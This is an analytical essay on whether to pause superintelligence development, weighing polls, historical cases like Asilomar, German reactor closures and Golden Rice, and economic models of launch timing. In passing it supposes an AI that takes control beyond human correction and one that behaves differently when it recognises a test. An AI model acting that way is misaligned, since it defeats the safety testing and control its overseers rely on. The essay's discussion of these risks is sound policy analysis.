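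The essay in New Humanist makes a better case against acting on fear of superintelligence. It warns that "Panics fade, but laws linger", and that frightened people may accept emergency powers they would otherwise reject. One example is a 2024 proposal to monitor the computing power that developers use for the most advanced AI. The proposal itself warned that such control could "infringe on civil liberties" and entrench authoritarian governments. But the essay also warns against doing too little, and recommends public debate, judicial review and laws that can expire. These concerns are reasons to write a law carefully, and a pause could address all of them if it ended unless a parliament renewed it.

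### The right to refuse

People are entitled to a say in what they have to live with. A town can refuse a casino without proving that it would ruin anyone, and superintelligence could affect everyone. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 5 percent of respondents said that AI development was being led by people or organisations that represented their interests. Forty-seven percent said it wasn't, and most of the rest said they didn't know enough to answer.

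This argument doesn't depend on whether the fear is accurate, which makes it hard to refute with forecasts. But it is an argument for doing what the public decides, so it would equally support faster development if the public wanted that. It supports restraint now only because so few people think AI is developing too slowly.

A poll answer also falls short of a considered decision, because someone who spends ten seconds saying that AI is moving too fast hasn't considered which cancer drugs a slower pace might delay. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) comes closer to such a decision with a questionnaire that describes experts' concerns and their critics' replies. Langdon Winner's citizens' panels would come closer still, because their members could question researchers.

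Even a well-informed majority may not be entitled to deny a dying patient a treatment merely because the technology behind it makes other people uneasy. A national vote also leaves out foreigners, who would share the risk if the country went ahead and might lose the benefits if it refused.

Jonas is awkward to cite in support of this right because he doubted that democracies could demand great sacrifices for future generations. Critics have accused him of favouring tyranny in an ecological emergency. Anyone who cites both Jonas and the will of the people needs to explain what should happen if voters are not frightened enough.

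### Restraint to avoid a backlash

Vicki Colvin warned that a new technology could go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankrupt. Her argument was that a little restraint now would protect the technology from much harsher treatment later, so it appeals even to people who think the public is wrong.

There are signs of a backlash. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become a prominent issue in major political races by October.

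Yet people keep using AI. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in the year before the Quinnipiac poll, while opinions of it got worse. People may dislike a technology for years without giving it up, so anger does not necessarily lead to the consequences this argument predicts.

Restraint might not calm people either. Some would take a pause as proof that the danger was real, since governments don't usually stop harmless research. To calm people, a pause would also have to address what they are angry about. In a Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent of those who opposed a local data centre said electricity costs were part of the reason, 64 percent said water use and 41 percent said noise. Those were the only reasons offered, so the poll doesn't measure how many were also thinking of superintelligence. But if the government banned superintelligence and let the data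 centre run ordinary chatbots, neighbours who object to higher electricity bills would still have to pay them.

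## What happened when fear slowed earlier technologies?

Fear has slowed several technologies since the 1970s, and researchers have tried to estimate the harm this caused. Governments can restrict something harmless because of a false alarm, or ignore a warning that turns out to be right. Either mistake can kill people, but the victims of a false alarm are harder to notice because nobody can tell, for example, which children a missing medicine would have saved.

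### Recombinant DNA: a pause of seven months

In the early 1970s, the biologists Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA, which bacteria could then copy. According to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, people feared that genes inserted into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, might let it spread cancer. In July 1974, leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to put off the most worrying experiments until they had assessed the danger. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

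The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules graded by risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed equipment and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and scientists were to postpone a few experiments. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) in May. The National Institutes of Health modelled its rules on the Asilomar ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The institutes relaxed their rules within a few years as experience accumulated.

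The moratorium ended quickly, partly because its purpose was narrow. The researchers wanted to know whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill, and they could reduce that risk with better containment before they knew exactly how large it was. They were also a small group who mostly knew one another, they depended on public money that a funder could withdraw, and nobody was selling a product yet.

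The pause delayed research by some months. It may have prevented very little, since laboratories have worked under much looser rules for decades without causing the feared epidemic. The alarm was probably false, or at least exaggerated, but it did little harm because the people who raised it had also planned how to end the pause.

### Nuclear power: lives saved and reactors closed

Fear of nuclear accidents and waste has lasted far longer and may have led to many more deaths. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution and the equivalent of 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated the same amount of electricity, and multiplied that amount by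 the number of deaths fossil fuels cause per unit. Their upper estimate was over 7.5 million deaths because estimates of the harm from coal vary so much, according to *Life-saving case for nuclear*, from the industry news site World Nuclear News.

Critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels and of choosing the worst estimates for coal. They denied both charges in their *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013). But their estimate of prevented deaths does depend heavily on which fuel they assume would have replaced nuclear power. Gas causes roughly a tenth as many deaths as coal per unit of electricity, so replacing half of the coal in their calculation with gas would cut the estimate by nearly half.

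Even an exact figure would show only how many lives existing reactors had saved. Estimating how many lives were lost because of fear would require knowing how many more reactors a calmer public would have accepted. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner point out that orders for new American reactors were already falling sharply before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended their construction. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 reactor projects and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing more expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Public opposition was only part of the reason, although it may also have raised costs by leading to stricter rules.

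Germany is a clearer case because politicians closed reactors that were still cheap to run. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 people protested, and the government shut eight of Germany's seventeen reactors within months. The last three closed in April 2023.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly records to train a model that predicts how much electricity each power plant would have generated with and without the nuclear closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution shortened people's lives.

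Their 2020 working paper with the same title gave a higher figure, about $12 billion. The blog post *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (Marginal Revolution, 2020) quotes that version's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. The revision is large enough that the exact amount shouldn't be given much weight. The comparison also assumes that the reactors would have kept running, but an earlier government had already arranged to close them all by 2022, and Angela Merkel's government had only recently postponed those closures. After Fukushima, Germany returned to the earlier plan, so the harm caused by the panic itself depends on how long the postponement would have lasted.

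The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. The world has had two major accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every thousand years on average. If a major accident cost €300 billion, closing those reactors would avoid about €0.3 billion a year in expected damage, a tenth of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's annual cost. Jarvis and colleagues likewise concluded that officials would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to justify the policy.

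Yet 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a particular death to a coal plant. Slovic's work on dread would predict the same reaction.

### Genetically modified crops and Golden Rice

European governments restricted genetically modified crops because many people feared harm to health and wildlife, or distrusted the companies that sold the seeds. The European Union approved no new ones between October 1998 and May 2004. Since 2015, member countries have been able to ban growing them, and more than half have. European shoppers lost little, since they could easily buy conventional food.

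The more serious charge is that fear of these crops harmed poor children elsewhere. Scientists added genes to Golden Rice so that the grain would produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make them more likely to die from infections. Scientists had a prototype by 1999, but Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and no country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021.

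Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that the delay in approving Golden Rice in India led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years over a decade. In their model, waiting can make sense when approval would be hard to undo and new evidence of harm might appear, but only if the feared harm is large enough to justify giving up the health benefits in the meantime. They calculated that India must have acted as if approval carried extra costs of at least $199 million a year.

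The $199 million measures how strongly officials resisted the rice and is not evidence that the rice would have done harm. The loss of 1.4 million life years would correspond to tens of thousands of deaths among young children, which is terrible but far fewer than the millions that some supporters say the rice could have prevented worldwide.

It is also unclear how much of the delay was due to fear. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice could have been ready in 2002. Washington University in St. Louis (2016) reported that the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists were to blame. In *Disembedding grain*, Stone and Glover say the main obstacle was breeding the new trait into varieties that grow well in the Philippines.

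Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation slowed the breeding. Governments approve each insertion of new genes separately, so testing many insertions at once was too expensive, and breeders had to cross a single one into local varieties. This is a good reason to blame caution for some of the delay, but not all of it, because plant breeding often takes longer than expected even without special rules. The estimate of 1.4 million is therefore probably too high.

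In April 2024, the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the rice's permit (PhilRice, 2024). PhilRice, the public institute that developed the local version, has since asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects of such crops, according to the Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*. The Rio Declaration uses the same phrase, but only to say that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. No new crop could meet a demand for full certainty that it is safe.

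### Warnings that governments ignored

The opposite mistake, ignoring warnings, can last even longer. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) describes when people first warned of various hazards, how governments responded, and what happened as a result.

Asbestos, a cheap fireproof mineral, is one of the worst cases of ignored warnings. A British factory inspector warned in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last kind until 1999. Manufacturers earned a great deal from it, and the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that ignoring the warnings led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, one of these cancers.

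The agency looked for false alarms too, but found none convincing enough for the 2001 volume. For a second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics had alleged that governments overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists later had at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected danger wasn't real. Just four passed:

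- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the United States tried to vaccinate its whole population against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin.** From 1977 American labels warned that the sweetener might cause cancer, as it did in rats.
- **Food irradiation.** American regulators were slow to allow a safe way of killing germs in food.
- **Corn blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have farmers plant extra corn because it expected a disease to destroy much of the harvest.

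Four false alarms out of 88 cases is weaker support for precaution than it seems, because the count depends heavily on how Hansen and Tickner defined a false alarm. About a third of the cases were real risks. In another third, including genetically modified crops, they thought that "the jury is still out". If all of those turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 35. They excluded nuclear power because critics of the restrictions had considered only some of its risks and ignored waste and cost. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

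Hansen and Tickner also excluded alarms that did not lead to regulation. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, even though health officials still recommended it. The fear did harm, but it doesn't count as a false alarm under their definition. The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, criticised the definition in an article on Cambridge Network. The group wrongly claimed that Hansen and Tickner considered the vaccine's safety unsettled, but it was right that their count misses some of the harm fear does.

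Precaution sometimes means going ahead, as it did with swine flu. President Gerald Ford said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution", and about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute. Governments face a similar trade-off if they prepare a pause on AI but wait for a warning sign before imposing it.

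### How similar is superintelligence?

These technologies differ from advanced AI in ways that affect both how hard restraint is and what a mistake would cost.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Nuclear power | Modified crops | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial and military value | Little as yet | High, with links to weapons | High for seed companies, little for armies | Very high for both |
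| Developers | A small community of scientists | Utilities and governments | Seed companies and public institutes | A few leading companies and many followers |
| Visibility | Low, but scientists published their work | High | High once planted | High for data centres, low for software |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Perhaps not, if a microbe spread | Only partly, but the damage is local or regional | Usually, though genes can spread | Not if AI took control |
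| Do small accidents come first? | None caused serious harm | Often | Problems can appear in field trials | Yes, but the lessons may not apply to stronger systems |

Asilomar, which supporters of a pause on AI often mention, was an unusually easy case. A biologist who paused research in 1974 might publish a paper a few months late, while an AI company that paused could lose its customers and investors, and its government might fear that an enemy would get ahead. Germany could close its reactors without worrying that French reactors would then threaten it. Britain's long delay in acting on asbestos may be a better guide to how governments behave when a dangerous product is profitable.

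Restraint is easier with AI because there are few leading companies and they need large data centres. But a data centre training a dangerous model may look exactly like one answering customers' questions, whereas an inspector can tell from outside whether a nuclear reactor is running.

Small accidents help prevent larger ones only if the right people learn from them. After Three Mile Island, American operators improved their training and control rooms, but seven years later the Soviet Union had a far worse accident at Chernobyl, with a different type of reactor. AI systems already make many small mistakes, but Agar and MIRI disagree about whether developers will learn enough from these to control much stronger systems. We can't settle that disagreement by studying past technologies, because none of them could plan around its makers' precautions.

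The first warnings about asbestos came from people who had seen sick workers, whereas warnings about superintelligence rest mostly on reasoning and on experiments with weaker systems. In this respect they are more like the fears about recombinant DNA, which seem to have been mistaken. But scientists working with recombinant DNA could limit the danger with containment methods they already understood, and developers do not yet have anything as dependable for a superintelligence.

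### Choosing cases to fit the conclusion

People who want to slow AI can cite asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as evidence that governments act too late, while those who want to build it faster can cite German reactors, Golden Rice and the swine flu vaccine as evidence that fear causes deaths. All these examples may be accurate, but they don't show how often alarms are justified. To find that out, researchers would have to take all the alarms raised in some period, including the forgotten ones, and check how each turned out. The European Environment Agency's first volume instead started with hazards that had mostly proved real, and Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from people who were looking for overreactions.

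Even a complete list could not include a correct warning of human extinction that people ignored, because nobody would be left to record it. Every past prediction that a technology would end humanity must therefore look like a false alarm or a danger that people avoided, however risky the technology really was. Humanity's long survival is some evidence that such dangers are rare, but most of that record involves technologies that could never have killed everyone, so it provides little evidence about one that might.

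## What would delay cost, and what would it buy?

We can't tell from past alarms whether to delay superintelligence, so philosophers and economists have tried to calculate the answer. They weigh the deaths that would occur during a delay against the risk that the delay would remove. Depending on their assumptions, they conclude anything from that people should accept a 97 percent chance of catastrophe to that people should refuse a 0.3 percent chance. Most of this gap comes from disagreement about whose lives count and what superintelligence would give them.

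### *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom took the impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever exist. If humanity could spread through space, the future might contain vastly more people than have ever lived. Each year of delay would then lose some of those lives, but extinction would lose all of them, so Bostrom favored caution over haste.

If civilisation could flourish for a billion equally valuable years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value. One percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years.

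The argument doesn't show that delay would make extinction less likely or, if it would, how long to wait. It also gives very little weight to the people who would die in the meantime, because they are a small share of everyone who might ever live.

### Surgery for people who are already dying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people alive now, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will still die later.

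His simplest model makes five assumptions:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live.
- If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years.
- If it fails, everyone dies immediately.
- The only options are to launch it now or never.
- Every year of life is equally valuable.

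If the probability of catastrophe is p, launching superintelligence gives the average person (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years of life. That is more than the 40 years they would have left without it whenever p is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, p would have to be below 33 percent. That limit would rise to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom has said that the 97 percent figure is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy under these assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The figure depends heavily on the assumption that everyone alive could expect another 1,400 years of life as soon as the launch succeeded. If people instead lived to 150, as Amodei predicts, the average person would have about 120 years left, and the limit would fall to 67 percent.

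### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom's second model needs four quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.07 percent.
- s is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk. At s = 0.10, the risk falls by about a tenth of its current level each year.
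- P is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.

Waiting one more year raises the chance of success by about s × P. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of what success would bring, or m₁. The cost is that a share m₀ of people die during the year, though they lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has probability 1 − P. The best moment to launch is when the gain from waiting has fallen to the cost:

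s × P + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − P)

Solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

With s = 0.10, this is about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, waiting a year at first adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of success and loses only 1.25 points. This advantage shrinks as the risk falls, and after about 9.5 years the gain no longer exceeds the loss. By then, a fifth of the people alive at the start have died.

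The same formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

| Safety progress (s) | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 0.03 | 44% | none | 4 years | 20 years |
| 0.10 | 19% | 4 months | 9.5 years | 14 years |
| 0.30 | 7% | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years |
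| 1.00 | 2% | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years |

The wait is short when safety research progresses fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It can also be short when progress is slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. At s = 0.01 and a risk of 50 percent, a year's delay adds only half a percentage point to the chance of success but still loses 1.25 points. So if researchers were making almost no progress on safety, people who counted only their own expected years would launch at once, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone.

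The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At a death rate of 0.75 percent and s = 0.10, the formula gives a launch risk of 6 percent and a wait of 21 years instead of 9.5. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between 9.5 and 21 years.

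Waiting too long also does less harm in this model than one might expect. If the risk starts at 50 percent and s is 0.10, an immediate launch gives the average person 700 expected years, and the best wait gives about 900. Waiting 20 years still gives about 810, and an immediate launch is better only if the wait would last more than 27 years.

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, addresses the same question for humanity as a whole. Here the danger of waiting is that a nuclear war or an engineered plague might destroy humanity first. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is x, the same reasoning gives a launch risk of x / (x + s). With x at 0.1 percent and s at 0.10, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50 percent.

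The two formulas differ mainly in the death rate, which is 2.5 percent a year for a person in Bostrom's model but perhaps 0.1 percent for humanity. Many people care about both and would choose something in between. Someone willing to give up a tenth of the 900 years for future generations would wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 7 percent instead of 19 percent.

### Discounting and risk aversion

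So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many economists discount the future. At a rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as one now. The 1,400 years then become equivalent to 33, and the 40 years to 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

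Discounting also makes some waits much longer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the case of a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, where discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. Because the result depends so heavily on these assumptions, the model gives little guidance when safety progress is slow.

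Bostrom also considers risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, so a life twice as long must be worth less than twice as much to them. Using a typical estimate from health economics, he reduces the value of extra years so that a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good.

These adjustments partly cancel out. If a 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model and 11.3 years with discounting. If life after success is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years, and adding risk aversion raises it to 8.4.

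### A short pause at the end

In the models above, safety improves at a constant rate and people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases. In the first, developers are still working towards AGI, and safety researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but developers haven't yet deployed it widely. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for the first few weeks or months of the second phase, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress stays fast for about a year, then slows as they run out of easier problems.

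The launch formula shows why this favours a short, late pause. Suppose the risk is 30 percent when the system is ready, and the first six months of work halve it. While progress is that fast, the formula gives a launch risk below 2 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. If progress then slows to s = 0.10, the launch risk rises to 19 percent. The actual risk is already below that, at 15 percent, so the pause should end.

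In many versions of this model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes it is best to speed up the first phase to reach the productive part of the second sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

The early burst of progress is an assumption. If MIRI is right about how powerful systems would behave, studying the finished system might teach researchers less than Bostrom hopes, and might be dangerous. The plan also relies on a company stopping just when its product becomes most valuable. Bostrom notes that the leading company could use its lead to do safety work, but that any lead is now only a few months.

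In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, so developers test it as they improve it. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of killing everyone, so a system with a 20 percent risk would pass four times out of five. Even these weak tests help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. This works only if the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

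### Häggström and other critics

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom one of his greatest influences on AI but finds the case for speed "abhorrent". He objects first to counting only people now alive, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. He also suspects Bostrom can disown the conclusion as a mere calculation while others use it to justify a race.

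Bostrom has replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had planned to add the impersonal analysis but left it for later work, "which might never get done". He also argues, correctly, that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. But governments' neglect of the future isn't a good standard for a decision that could end humanity.

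Häggström next objects that the models count how long and how well people live, but not what they want. Someone may want humanity to continue after her own death. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, because the young want their grandparents to live and the old want their grandchildren to be safe. But that argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

Häggström guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people want to live longer. It may also suggest that they would be reluctant to gamble the time they have.

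The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, since a patient decides about her own body, while whoever launches superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He has said elsewhere that the process that decides the outcome will probably not be "maximally legitimate", so the useful question is how people might nudge it. That prediction may be realistic, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent.

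Consent matters more because people's interests differ. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and s is 0.10. By Bostrom's formula, someone with nine years left should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worse off should launch sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But in this example, an immediate launch would impose a 50 percent chance of death on a healthy child to save people near the end of their lives.

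Other critics have pointed out that the arithmetic of Bostrom's simplest model is the same if 97 percent of people die for certain and the rest live for 1,400 years, instead of there being a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would call that bargain monstrous, even though it would leave survivors to continue the species. Bostrom answers that killing some people to benefit others may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, and that the bargain would create extreme inequality. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

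The models also treat death as the worst outcome, but a superintelligence controlled by a cruel government could keep people alive in misery. If failure were as bad as success is good, the limit in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Less powerful AI might help researchers find drugs that slow ageing, and some people hope to preserve their brains until doctors can revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait. He thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years if people were confident that a treatment would soon slow age-related decline by 90 percent. But he thinks progress has been slow so far, and notes that hardly anyone signs up for brain preservation. Critics reply that he should have estimated how likely such treatments are, rather than only exploring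 what would follow if one arrived.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to develop advanced AI. Without it, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. With it, either everyone dies at once or the economy grows by 30 percent a year forever. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. In their preferred version of the model, she should develop it only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

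The main reason is that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure the benefit of consumption C, expressed as a multiple of the bare minimum for survival, with a standard formula:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 1, where the formula becomes a logarithm, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, so growth can always make people much better off. Above 1, the total benefit has a ceiling, which is 2 at θ = 1.5, a value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. If people are already close to that ceiling, even enormous growth can add almost nothing, while extinction would take away all the benefit they have.

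How close they are depends on how far above the minimum they live today. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the bare minimum, since that starting value reproduces them at every θ. It looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would make the minimum one dollar a year. A multiple of 50 is more plausible, and it changes the results a great deal:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk at 47,000 times the minimum | Highest acceptable risk at 50 times the minimum |
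|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

The limit of 0.28 percent is therefore much too precise, and probably too low even under Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions. That doesn't undermine their broader point that if money soon stops making people much happier, faster growth is a poor reason to risk extinction.

Their planner also gives little weight to the distant future. She would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after that counts for only about 0.3 percent of the total. *Astronomical Waste* doesn't discount future lives, so it supports far more caution about late disasters.

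### Jones on wealth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones explains much of the remaining gap. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he considers AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and he asks how long to keep using it. Suppose it raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption.

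Suppose a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. At θ = 1, it takes 40 years of growth for that value to reach ten years of consumption, by which time the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. At θ = 2, it takes less than five years, and the total risk is about 4 percent. As people get richer, they gain less from another increase in consumption and have more to lose by dying.

Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, because it gives people more years to enjoy what they have. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. In Bostrom's own model, with the same 3 percent discount rate that Growiec and Prettner use, people who could live for 1,400 years instead of 40 would accept a risk of up to 44 percent even if nobody got any richer.

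Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would strengthen the case for AI. They reply that humanity would probably survive natural disasters for at least a few hundred thousand years, so AI could add far more extinction risk than it removed. This is a good answer if what matters is that humanity continues, but it doesn't help a person who expects to die in 40 years either way. If one person's death and another's birth cancel out, longer lives add little and the low limit applies again.

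People who want superintelligence soon and people who want it safe both have reason to spend more on safety. Even at θ = 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. In Bostrom's model, when the risk starts at 50 percent, doubling s from 0.10 to 0.20 would shorten the best wait from 9.5 to 7.7 years and lower the risk at launch from 19 to 11 percent.

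### Could faster growth make people safer?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that slowing growth can increase the risk of extinction. In their theory, which Aschenbrenner first set out in 2020, humanity may be in a dangerous period, advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Risk first rises with wealth, then falls, because as people get richer they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety.

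Growing faster could then be safer even if it made each year more dangerous. A century with a 1 percent yearly risk leaves humanity a 37 percent chance of survival. If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5 percent but shortened the dangerous period to 50 years, the chance would rise to 47 percent.

This theory depends on people remaining able to spend more on safety when they want to. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that has taken control and whose goals nobody can change. If growth makes the world more dangerous and the AI does nothing to reduce the danger, extinction eventually becomes certain. The theory is therefore a better argument against slowing the whole economy than against slowing AI, the one technology that might take decisions about safety away from people.

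### Learning while going slowly

All these models assume the danger can be quantified, but people might also learn during a delay whether the danger is real. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that might turn out to be harmful, in a society that learns about the harm over time. They find that society should usually adopt the technology gradually, starting slowly and speeding up if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a more promising technology more slowly, because there is more to lose once people depend on it.

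People also learn by using a technology, since some faults appear only at a large scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company irreversibly decides how far to scale up a technology. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it either ignores some of the harm to other people or takes an unusually large share of the gains. Scaling up quickly may lock in a disaster, while waiting delays the benefits.

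They prove that the regulator can protect society best against the worst case with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by a given date. She sets the cap by working out how fast she would go if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. She raises it faster if the news is good and holds it steady if the news is bad. For AI, this might mean a limit on the compute in a training run that rises every six months unless tests or accidents reveal a serious problem.

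The company may always go slower than the limit, but it would do so only if it had learned something that made waiting worthwhile. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, society should welcome its caution. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the speed limit is the only policy giving this protection that the regulator would never later have reason to replace with a better one.

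A rising limit has an advantage over a fixed launch date or a permanent ban, because nobody has to know the probability of catastrophe or commit to a decision before the evidence arrives. The proof doesn't show how fast the limit should rise, which still depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger. It also assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can impose penalties severe enough to deter any company from exceeding the limit.

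## Could a slowdown work, and could it backfire?

Even a regulator who could limit the pace of AI development at home would have no power over companies in other countries. So people who think a slowdown would be worthwhile may still doubt that anyone could achieve one, and a badly run attempt could be worse than none.

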